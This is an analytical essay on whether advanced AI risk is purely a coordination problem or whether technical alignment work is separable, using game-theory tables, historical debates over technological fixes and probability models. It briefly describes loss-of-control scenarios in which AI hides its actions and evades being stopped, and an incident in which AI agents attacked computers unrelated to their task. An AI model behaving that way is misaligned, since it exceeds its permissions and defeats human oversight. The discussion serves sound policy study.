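# Is advanced AI risk only a problem of human coordination, or is technical work separable?

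## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence systems that can do most skilled intellectual work, including systems more capable than people. Some researchers think such systems could do enormous harm, up to human extinction. People who worry about this hold two quite different views of what kind of problem it is.

On one view, AI risk is a problem of human coordination, because nobody has to build a dangerous AI system and the danger would vanish if everyone agreed not to. On the other view, it is an engineering problem, because someone has to work out how to make a very capable machine reliably do what people want, and engineers can do that whatever governments and companies agree or fail to agree on.

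Few people hold either view without qualification, but some come close. The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem*, asks what would stop the heads of a few AI companies, who call AI a huge risk, from arranging a pause with one another and with China's leader. On the engineering side, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, writes that the technical problem increasingly looks solvable. The disagreement matters in practice because it affects whether the next capable person, or the next million dollars, should go to technical research or to negotiation.

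### What people fear from advanced AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, points out in *The Problem* that the leading AI companies openly say they want to build AI general enough to do anything a human can do. This goal is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. "Advanced AI" sets a slightly lower bar, requiring AI to do most skilled intellectual work rather than all of it.

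The fear that gets the most attention is loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions for this. The system must be capable of undermining human control, for instance by hiding what it does or evading attempts to stop it. It must tend to use that capability. And people must have deployed it where it has, or can gain, the access to do damage. The first two conditions are mostly facts about the machine, while the third is a decision somebody makes, so even this basic description makes the danger partly technical and partly a matter of human choice.

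Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some think extinction is plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch problems in time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, puts catastrophic risks in a separate category because the conditions that could trigger them remain poorly understood.

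Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, such as attacking computer networks or developing biological weapons. Making a system obey its user does nothing to prevent misuse by that user, and may make it worse.

Developers also compete with each other. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and countries face a similar choice when they think other countries are not taking precautions. Bengio and colleagues use the term "race to the bottom" for the result, in which competitors cut safety precautions step by step. They discuss this pressure as an obstacle to managing risk and do not include it in their list of risks. That seems mostly right, because competition does much of its harm by making accidents and misuse more likely. But it can also do some harm directly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*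 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, lists instability between great powers, escalating to conflict, among the dangers of hurrying.

### Alignment and AI governance

Alignment is the technical work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. It is needed because developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs score well on some measure, and developers cannot fully predict how the resulting system will behave.

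*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes two ways for this to go wrong. In a specification failure, people give the system the wrong target. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, retell a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an AI player for its score in a boat-racing game. The player learned to circle, crashing into things and collecting points, without ever finishing the race. In a generalisation failure, the target is fine but the system learns something else. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI player to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the player ignored it and went to the old spot.

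People also use "alignment" in a much broader sense. Gabriel and Ghazavi distinguish alignment with a person's instructions, with the intentions behind them, with preferences, and with values. They observe that most technical research considers one person and one machine. If the aim is a system that fits the values of a whole society, whose members reasonably disagree, people have to decide together which principles it should follow, and alignment "necessarily has a social and political dimension". That may be right, but if alignment includes a political settlement by definition, the definition alone makes it inseparable from politics, and there is nothing left to investigate. The engineering view is most likely to be true under the narrow meaning, which concerns what developers and users intend.

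Even the narrow meaning leaves room for disagreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the difficulty of the technical problem as hotly disputed, partly because there can be no decisive evidence until developers have built sufficiently capable systems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues against the assumption that alignment can be solved once and for all, after which development can safely resume. It instead describes alignment as an ongoing task that changes as the AI's surroundings change, and that adds to political measures without replacing them.

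AI governance is the laws, agreements, standards and institutions that determine who builds and uses AI, and how. Some of this governance is technical, so "technical work" covers more than alignment. The World Internet Conference's definition of coordinated governance, for example, includes evaluating AI systems and verifying that developers keep their commitments, both of which require technical training. Its writing group used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern the most capable AI, and most did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and verification.

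### Three situations that share a name

A coordination problem, in the broad sense, is a situation in which several parties would all be better off acting together but may fail to. The term covers at least three situations, which need different solutions. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, represents each situation as a small table. In the tables below, two parties each choose one of two actions without knowing the other's choice. Each cell gives the row party's payoff, then the column party's. The numbers are invented and matter mainly for showing how each party ranks the outcomes.

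Take two computer makers choosing a plug for their machines. Neither cares which plug wins. Both lose if the plugs don't fit.

| Choosing a common standard | Maker 2: plug A | Maker 2: plug B |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker 1: plug A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Maker 1: plug B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here a signal is enough. If the first maker announces plug A and the second believes it, the second has no reason to choose anything else, and nobody needs to police the result. Bengio and colleagues reserve the word "miscoordination" for roughly this: the parties share a goal and still fail to match their behaviour. (Real fights over standards are usually nastier, since each firm tends to prefer its own plug.)

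The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. In the AI version, the hunters are two developers, and each can either wait until it knows its system is safe or go ahead without knowing.

| Stag hunt | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer 1 presses ahead** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

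A developer does better to hold back if its rival holds back (4 against 3) and to press ahead if its rival presses ahead (2 against 0). So both holding back and both pressing ahead are stable outcomes, meaning that neither developer gains by changing course alone. Both prefer the first, but mistrust can still lead them to the second. Suppose a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth 4*q* on average, and pressing ahead is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*, so holding back is better only when *q* is above two thirds. If each developer is only sixty per cent sure that the other will hold back, each does better on average to press ahead, even though both would prefer that neither did.

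Each developer needs assurance, meaning grounds for believing that the other is holding back. A promise alone may not provide them. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a treaty in a stag hunt does not strictly need enforcement, because nobody who trusts the other side wants to break it, and that the hard part is verification, meaning checking that the parties are keeping the agreement.

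Now change one number. Let the reward for pressing ahead while the other holds back rise from 3 to 5.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer 1 presses ahead** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Pressing ahead is now the better choice whatever the other developer does (5 against 4, or 2 against 0). Both therefore press ahead and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Assurance doesn't help, because a developer certain that its rival would hold back would still do better by pressing ahead. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects questioned separately.

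Fixing this requires a rule with a large enough penalty. A fine of 3 points for pressing ahead makes holding back a developer's best choice whatever its rival does. A fine of 1.5 points removes the temptation to exploit a rival who holds back, but a developer that expects its rival to press ahead will still press ahead too. The situation is then a stag hunt again, and each developer needs assurance that the other will hold back.

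Everyday descriptions of the AI race rarely show which table applies. The essay *What if we just didn’t build AGI* describes a situation in which everyone privately agrees that a headlong rush is madness, but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. That fits the second and third tables equally well. To choose between them, we would need to know whether a developer would still rush if it were certain that the others had stopped.

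Specialists disagree too. Philip Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, starts his analysis of the United States and China from a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues find that either game can arise. If the expected gain from trying to reach AGI first exceeds the shared cost of a rushed and risky AGI, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is greater, they are in a stag hunt, where mutual restraint and mutual rushing are both stable. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reaches a similar result and argues that, by the company heads' own estimates, the danger is high enough to make the race a stag hunt. So which game the rivals are in depends partly on how dangerous the technology is, which they cannot settle by negotiating.

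### The strong and weak forms of the reduction claim

The reduction claim is that AI risk is only a coordination problem. People switch between a weak and a strong form of it. The weak form is that the danger would be gone if everyone who could build dangerous AI agreed not to and kept to the agreement. The strong form is that technical work is therefore not needed.

Even if coordination alone could prevent the risk from advanced AI, technical work could still be useful. If everyone on a flood plain agreed to move uphill, no flood would drown them, but levees may still be worth the money because some people may not move and moving may be expensive. Those who do move also need someone to work out how high the water could rise.

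The engineering view holds that alignment is separable, which could mean that it can be defined, valued or carried out without reference to governance. These are three different claims. The engineering view and the weak form of the reduction claim could both be true, if agreement and engineering were two independent ways to avoid the risk. Both could also be false, so the engineering view is not the opposite of the reduction claim. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, personally estimates that people could bring the existential risk from misaligned AI down to 7%, given both political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work.

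### Why past technical emergencies are a fair test

Arguments about advanced AI mostly concern events that have not happened, so each side can easily imagine the future that suits it. For older technical emergencies, there is a record of what people did. Around 2000, many computer programs were at risk of failing because they stored years as two digits. Several times, engineers have had to replace the internet's protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data. Organisations are now replacing encryption that future quantum computers could break. Each case involved a technical fault or limit that many parties had to act on.

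For each case, one can ask what nobody yet knew, what people knew but had not done, and which of the two delayed progress. If organisations put off using a good fix for years, that supports the coordination view. If everyone was willing to act but no one knew how, the obstacle was technical.

The same questions apply to AI. Bengio and colleagues sort the obstacles to managing AI risk in a similar way, putting gaps in scientific understanding in one category and market failures and coordination among institutions in others. Many of the market and coordination problems would remain even if researchers closed the scientific gaps. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) finds plenty of work on AI risks, including formal models of races, but less that compares the structure of AI governance with that of other coordination failures.

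Some problems will be hard to classify as either technical or coordination problems. People sometimes know of a fix but don't use it because it costs too much or breaks equipment they already own. The quickest remedy may be for an engineer to make the fix cheaper, even though an outsider would call the problem a failure to act.

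## The argument that refusing to build dangerous AI would be enough

People who argue that AI risk is a coordination problem often ask rhetorically who is making anyone build dangerous AI. The argument behind this question has four premises.

1. An AI catastrophe requires someone to build a dangerous system and run it.
2. The people able to do that are few and known, and they are free to stop.
3. If all of them refrained, the risk would be gone.
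4. A harm that would vanish if everyone acted otherwise is a coordination problem.

The third premise alone is nearly the weak form of the reduction claim. The second makes that claim more relevant in practice, since an agreement among a handful of people is much easier to imagine than one among eight billion. The fourth turns a claim about what would help into a claim about what kind of problem this is. None of the premises is about technical work, so the strong form, which holds that such work is unnecessary, needs a further step that people rarely state.

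Unlike an asteroid, an AI system can't arrive unless someone builds it. Grace (2022) starts from this point in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. People who fear a machine that would seize control of the world could try to build a safer machine first, or they could try to keep anyone from building such machines while the danger is unclear. Grace thought the second option obvious enough to deserve at least some consideration.

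The argument's one weakness is that people can run a dangerous system without knowing that it is dangerous. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Somebody decided to run a swarm of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do.

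### Whether the builders are free to stop

Grace's April 2026 post defends the second premise in unusually concrete terms. The company heads she has in mind are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. If these four decided on a pause, she asks, couldn't they persuade the other people they needed, or work out how to police it? She also asks whether the problem with China's leader is that he won't talk to them, that he can't be reasoned with, or that they have nothing he wants.

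Five months later, on 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for slower development at 10 a.m. New York time. Musk endorsed it about an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes companies that rarely agree setting aside years of feuds in nine hours. This is decent but partial evidence for Grace's argument, because the supposedly impossible conversation took less than a day.

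They agreed to much less than a pause, though, and did not define "slow". Berkowitz noted that nothing similar was happening in China, and David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. At the end of November, Anthropic accepted part of the challenge. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI*, a newsletter piece on the plan (Parekh, 2026).

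The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticizes Anthropic's pacing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of models separate us from the point of no return, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days per model but has not adopted that wait voluntarily. Häggström thinks this gets the ethics backwards, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do.

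The widespread agreement may have produced little restraint partly because "free to stop" is ambiguous. One reader who replied to Grace distinguished owned power from borrowed power. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis hold their power partly on condition that their companies keep making progress, so any of them who called a halt might soon be replaced by someone who wouldn't. Another reader doubted that chief executives control their companies as fully as they like people to think. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) says the leading developers could, in theory, slow down at any time, but lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

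A defender of the reduction claim can accept every item on that list and still hold that the problem is one of coordination, because the items are reasons why coordination is difficult. They do count against Grace's suggestion that this coordination problem is easy.

Other defenders would limit access to computing power rather than rely on the goodwill of company heads. The AI researcher David Krueger, in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee published by openparliament.ca, argued that developers are mistaken to think a halt impossible, because the race cannot continue at anything like its present pace if nobody anywhere can get huge stocks of computer chips or the energy to run them in data centres. The decision would then rest with whoever controls the supply, so the limit would work even on a developer who wanted to press ahead.

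The second premise, that dangerous AI has few possible builders, holds because building it takes rare and costly equipment. As training gets cheaper, the number of possible builders grows. An agreement that works for ten years still seems well worth having, but the premise holds only for a limited time, and nobody knows how long.

### What refraining would cost

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. If every rival kept a promise to stop, the worry about authoritarian states would disappear, but his other reasons would remain, and they count against the premise that universal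 restraint would solve the problem.

He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, refraining from building AI would mean giving up real benefits, and whether that is justified depends on how large the danger is. Call the benefit of advanced AI *B*, the loss in a catastrophe *D*, and the chance that building leads to catastrophe *p*. Building is then worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pD* on average and refraining is worth zero, so refraining is better when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *D*). If a catastrophe would be twenty times as bad as success would be good, the threshold is one in twenty-one, or just under five per cent. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at ten per cent should refrain, and someone who puts it at two per cent should build. The numbers are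 invented, and the calculation treats humanity as one person, but it shows that "the risk would be gone if everyone refrained" can be true without giving anybody a good reason to refrain.

Defenders of a halt have a strong answer, which is that they want to postpone the benefits, and postponing them is much less harmful than giving them up. Suppose the loss from a delay equals a tenth of *B*, and the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from *p* to *r*. Waiting is better when (*p* − *r*)(*B* + *D*) is more than a tenth of *B*. If a catastrophe is again twenty times as bad as success is good, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about half a percentage point.

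But the delay has to lower the danger, which won't happen if everyone just waits. Amodei says he thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. People could also use the time to build better institutions. Either way, a temporary halt is worth having because of the work people do during it, and much of that work is technical. Only a permanent halt could do without alignment research, and it would mean losing all of *B*.

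A defender might also say that people only have to give up dangerous AI, not AI in general. Someone then has to decide which AI is dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer pause certain work when its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers pause related work once notified. They would resume after someone has analysed the dangerous capabilities and put adequate precautions in place. Such an agreement depends on how well the tests detect those capabilities. Amodei faces the same problem of where to draw the line with AI that improves AI, which ranges from models that write routine code for filtering data to models that design their successors without human involvement. His waiting period is an attempt to draw the line somewhere in between.

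Häggström argues that developers should stop well short of the line. He compares them to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon with no idea where the edge is. Slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 doesn't help much, and the driver should stop the car. This is a sensible way to act under ignorance, and a rule that bans all very large training runs would need far less testing than one that bans only dangerous runs. But the broader rule would also block many harmless systems, and their benefits would be lost. Technical knowledge makes a narrower ban possible, which would sacrifice fewer benefits and so might be easier to get people to accept.

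### When the parties disagree about the danger

The person who puts the chance of catastrophe at two per cent and the person who puts it at ten expect different payoffs from a treaty. If the first refuses to sign, the reason is a disagreement about the risk rather than a failure to coordinate. A coordination problem requires that all the parties would be better off acting together, and by the first person's estimate the treaty makes things worse.

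Some people do seem to be in this position. One of the replies to Grace attributes to Anthropic the view that alignment is probably easy with methods like Anthropic's. If alignment is easy, the race is mostly a contest over who gets the larger share. Krueger testified that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and regard this as the next step in evolution. Better communication or more trust would not bring people with either view into an agreement. Evidence might change the mind of someone who thinks alignment is easy. A government could also overrule both groups, but this kind of governance would hardly count as coordination.

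Agreement about the facts does not remove the coordination problem either. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nate Sharpe imagines two people with a button. Pressing it has a ten per cent chance of killing them both. If they survive, whoever pressed it gets a million dollars, and the next press is ten percentage points more dangerous. Suppose each values their own life at five million dollars. The first to press gains $400,000 on average (0.9 × $1 million − 0.1 × $5 million), while the other loses $500,000. A second press, with a twenty per cent chance of death, isn't worth it for either of them, so each has reason to press first. If each has an even chance of doing so, each loses $50,000 on average, and both would gain from a rule against pressing.

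People who disagree can sometimes make a deal too. Suppose one person thinks the button has a one per cent chance of killing them and expects to gain $940,000 from pressing it, while another thinks the chance is fifty per cent and expects to lose $2.5 million. The second could pay the first $1.5 million not to press it, and both would come out ahead by their own estimates. Grace asks whether the company heads have anything that China's leader wants, which could make a similar bargain possible. The worried party would need to have enough to offer, and the other would have to be trusted to keep the agreement.

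Some defenders also suspect that the disagreement is partly insincere. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* calls it "awfully convenient" that people with billions of dollars and their status at stake insist that coordination could never happen. The post urges them to sign a public statement, which would make it harder for everyone to assume that the others would refuse. Asking them to sign is an easy and reasonable test of sincerity, but it can't show who is right about the danger, since people with a financial interest in a belief are sometimes correct.

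### A premise that fits nearly every accident

The argument depends on the premise that any harm is a coordination problem if it wouldn't happen were everyone to act differently. That premise is too broad, because it also covers engineering failures. If everyone had switched off their computers on 31 December 1999 and left them off, no program would have misread the year 2000. The two-digit date would therefore count as a coordination problem, and the programmers who spent years finding and repairing it would have been working on a side issue. Bridge collapses would also count, since a bridge can't hurt anyone if nobody builds or crosses it.

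The same reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion, that loss of control over AI is only a technical problem. It would not happen if engineers knew how to make every system reliably do what its developers intend, and if using that knowledge had no drawbacks. Loss of control can't be both only a technical problem and only a coordination problem, so the fact that a remedy would work isn't enough to show what kind of problem it solves.

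The defenders' best reply is that giving up computers in 1999 would have done far more harm than giving up advanced AI would today. By 1999 banks, hospitals and power companies depended on their computers, and switching them off would have been a far worse disaster than the fault. Hardly anything yet depends on a machine more capable than its makers. The premise should therefore say that a harm is a coordination problem if everyone could avoid it by acting together and all of them would find the sacrifice worthwhile.

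That change improves the argument by excluding Y2K, and the repaired premise also matches the ordinary meaning of a coordination problem. But whether AI risk meets the new condition depends on how large the danger is and how valuable the benefits are, so nobody can establish that AI risk is a coordination problem without first learning a good deal about AI. The reply also gets weaker each year that people hand more of their work to AI systems, because stopping then looks more like switching off the computers.

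### The older dispute over technical fixes

Much of this argument took place sixty years ago, over bombs, water and birth control. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, reports that Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, argued that social problems are hard to solve because many people have to be persuaded to behave differently, whereas technical problems take far fewer decisions. His example was the Manhattan Project, which was comparatively simple to organise once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. He therefore wondered how often engineers could get round a social problem by turning it into a technical one.

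His examples mostly work by reducing how much persuasion is needed. With an intrauterine device, a woman makes one decision instead of deciding every day to take a contraceptive pill. Safer cars protect drunk drivers even when campaigns fail to change their behavior. Engineers could remove the salt from seawater with cheap nuclear power instead of persuading Californians to give up their green lawns. (He expected huge plants of this kind on many dry coasts within twenty years, which did not happen.) For AI, the equivalent would be an alignment method that added no cost, so nobody would have to persuade developers to use it.

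Weinberg was more cautious about technological fixes than his reputation suggests. He granted that they tend to be incomplete, often replace one social problem with another, and require social action to put into effect. He wrote that technology "will never replace social engineering", though it can buy time.

His boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought might be the nearest thing to a quick fix for war because it left people no rational alternative to peace. The biologist Garrett Hardin started from the opposite judgement in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which opens with two experts on nuclear weapons, J. B. Wiesner and H. F. York. They had concluded that the arms race, in which both sides were gaining military power but losing security, "has no technical solution". They thought that looking for one in science alone would make things worse.

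Hardin argued that a whole class of problems has no technical solution, meaning one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and asks for little or no change in people's values. He pictured a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's remedy was coercion agreed to by the people subject to it, which works like a fine in a prisoner's dilemma.

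Hardin's argument is probably the closest precursor to the reduction claim, but it gives little support to the claim's strong form. He argued that technique alone cannot solve certain problems, which leaves open whether technique is needed. His herdsmen also have an advantage that AI developers lack, because they know what a cow eats and can see that the grass is running out.

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) doubted that either engineers or society were in charge of technology. He described "technological drift", in which people adopt many technologies for narrow reasons and the technologies then interact in ways nobody anticipated. He wrote that people remain the users and controllers of their machines as a matter of logic, but that this is little consolation.

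He took one example from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s. The machines let them do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals tame. The reindeer went wild and had fewer calves, possibly from the strain of the mechanised roundups. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines, and sold their animals. A society of near equals soon had clear winners and losers. The herders who bought snowmobiles did so freely, but nobody had chosen this result. They could have prevented it if they had all refused snowmobiles, but by the time they could see the trouble, they had already given up the old way of herding.

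Winner had no patience with studies of technology that conclude that it is now up to mankind to decide. "Poor mankind," he remarked, is left with the responsibility. His complaint applies fairly well to an argument that stops after showing that everyone could refrain from building dangerous AI. He was equally unhappy with the opposite approach, which looks only at the people behind a machine. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1986) calls this approach a useful corrective but says that, "taken literally", it suggests technical things do not matter at all. That suggestion is very close to the strong form of the reduction claim.

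The essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* gives a military example of drift. Fighting speeds up as armies automate, so military analysts tell their civilian superiors to hand still more control to machines, and people lose control although nobody wanted to. The building of frontier AI looks rather different from the herders' case, because the builders are few and have been describing the danger in public before it arrives. A belief in drift can also help to bring it about, since company heads who are sure that nobody can stop are unlikely to try. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

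### What is left of the weak form

The weak form is the conditional claim that the danger from advanced AI would not arise if everyone able to build dangerous AI refrained and kept refraining. None of the objections above refutes it, and the events of September 2026 make the first steps toward an agreement to refrain look less far-fetched than they did in the spring.

Keeping up such an agreement may itself require engineers. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies, warns that AI may soon advance faster than people can understand or control it. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop both. The signatories know how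 the systems work and want the option of slowing down, and they think some of the tools needed to do so are technical.

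## What it would mean for technical work to be separable

Alignment is separable from governance in definition if engineers can state the problem without mentioning society. It is separable in value if progress on it is worth the same however well people coordinate. It is separable in practice if different people can do the two kinds of work with little contact between them.

Work can be separable in some of the three senses and not others, as lock-making shows. A locksmith can define a good lock as one that opens only with the right key, without mentioning crime, and can make one without talking to the police. But a better lock is worth far more in a town full of burglars than in a town with none, so lock-making is separable in definition and in practice but not in value. Separability in value matters most to someone deciding where to put the next million dollars, and it is the hardest of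 the three to establish.

### Stating the problem without mentioning society

The philosopher Nick Bostrom said of alignment, "that's a technical problem," in a newspaper interview quoted in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*. He has a good case if alignment is meant narrowly, as making a system do what its user intends, because that involves one person and one machine. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call this single/single delegation and distinguish it from cases with many people, many systems or both.

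Researchers can state parts of the problem as exact mathematics. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* collects proofs about how hard it is to check that an AI system has a stated property. For one common type of neural network, checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the network grows. The paper uses these results to argue that nobody will find a general procedure for certifying AI systems. But the results also show that part of alignment is separable in definition, since the proofs don't mention society.

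The same paper argues that alignment as a whole can't be defined apart from its surroundings, partly because people can easily reconstruct an intention after the fact. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later did great harm, someone judging by results could call the system that invented them misaligned, even though it had done what everyone wanted at the time. The paper proposes fixing the target in advance, as courts do when they judge negligence by what a person could have known when they acted.

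Fixing the target doesn't remove every difficulty. The paper describes a hypothetical system that helps a drug company improve how a molecule binds to a protein. This looks harmless, but a new pathogen might rely on nearly the same binding, and the system's help would then be useful to someone making a weapon. Whether the system should have helped depends on facts that nobody yet knows. AI systems may also change what people want, which would change the target itself.

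These are strong objections to the idea that engineers could align AI with human values once and for all, but they are much weaker against the narrow meaning. The drug company's staff intended to get help with a protein and they got it, so in this sense the system was aligned with its users, and preventing the weapon is someone else's job. But anyone can make a problem separable in definition by leaving out the social part, and the more they leave out, the less a solution will guarantee.

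### Working apart

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside each part. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends on the aggregate behavior of the others but not on the details.

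Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building has nearly the same temperature. Suppose, for illustration, that a temperature difference between two cubicles in one room halves every hour, and a difference between two rooms halves every hundred hours. After five hours, about 3% of the difference between the cubicles remains, compared with about 97% of the difference between the rooms. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

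Simon thought that the boundaries between departments in an organisation work much like the walls between rooms. The boundary between alignment research and governance could work the same way. A researcher studying why a network misbehaves needs to talk to other researchers every day but rarely to a treaty negotiator. The negotiator can ignore the details of the experiments but needs a few summary facts, such as how much safe systems cost and whether an inspector can tell them from unsafe ones. The researcher needs some summary facts in return, such as how much time is left and how much extra cost companies will bear.

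On this account, the two groups can work apart from week to week but not indefinitely. How long they can go without contact depends on how fast the summary facts change. If the cost of making AI safe changes every few months, a negotiator who asks about it every five years will be using an outdated figure.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured a related divide, between research on AI safety and research on AI ethics. In the paper's usage, safety mostly means keeping capable systems under control, and ethics mostly means fairness and present harms. The study covered 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that share rose to 89.7% when the 200 best-connected authors were removed from the network. More than 85% of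 the connections between the fields came from 5% of the papers.

The figures show that people with closely related concerns can publish for years with little contact, but they don't measure the distance between alignment and governance, since both of these fields are research. Roytburg and Miller regard the lack of contact as a failing. Simon's account suggests that it needn't be one, as long as the summary facts pass between the fields, but a connection that depends on so few people could easily break.

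### What progress is worth

Let *t* be the chance that technical work succeeds and *c* the chance that coordination succeeds, and suppose for now that the two are independent. If either is enough to keep people safe, the chance of safety is 1 − (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*). If safety requires both, the chance is *tc*.

With *t* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, the chance of safety is 0.6 if either is enough, and raising *t* by 0.1 increases it to 0.68. If both are needed, the chance of safety is only 0.1, and the same technical progress increases it to 0.12. The gain is four times as large in the first case. The table gives the gain for other values of *c*.

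| Gain in safety from raising *t* by 0.1 | *c* = 0.2 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Both are needed | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The value of technical work depends on how well coordination is going, so the two are not separable in value. If either is enough on its own, technical work is worth most when coordination is going badly, because it can make up for that failure. If both are needed, technical work is worth most when coordination is going well, because otherwise good methods are wasted.

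Technical work becomes separable for someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely, because they should expect a gain of 0.05 in every column, whatever the state of coordination. This is a coincidence, and it disappears if they think either case is more likely.

The model also bears on how to divide effort. With *t* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.2, raising *c* by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the overall chance of success, whether either effort is enough or both are needed. Raising *t* by 0.1 adds 0.08 if either is enough, so technical progress helps more in that case. If both are needed, it adds only 0.02, so coordination helps more. More generally, it is better to help the effort that is already ahead if one success is enough, and the one that is behind if both are needed. This assumes that a step of 0.1 is equally hard on each side, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

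The strong form of the reduction claim amounts to a third formula, in which the chance of safety is *c*. Technical work then has value only if it raises *c*, for instance by making an agreement easier to check.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that many safety techniques may fail for the same reasons, which would make the risk of catastrophe much higher than it seems. Technical work and coordination could also fail together, because a race to build AI leaves researchers little time and makes agreement harder. In the extreme case, coordination succeeds only if technical work does too. With the original numbers, the chance of safety when either is enough falls from 0.6 to 0.5, because coordination adds nothing. When both are needed, the chance rises from 0.1 to 0.2, because technical work succeeds whenever coordination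 does.

### Finding a method and getting everyone to use it

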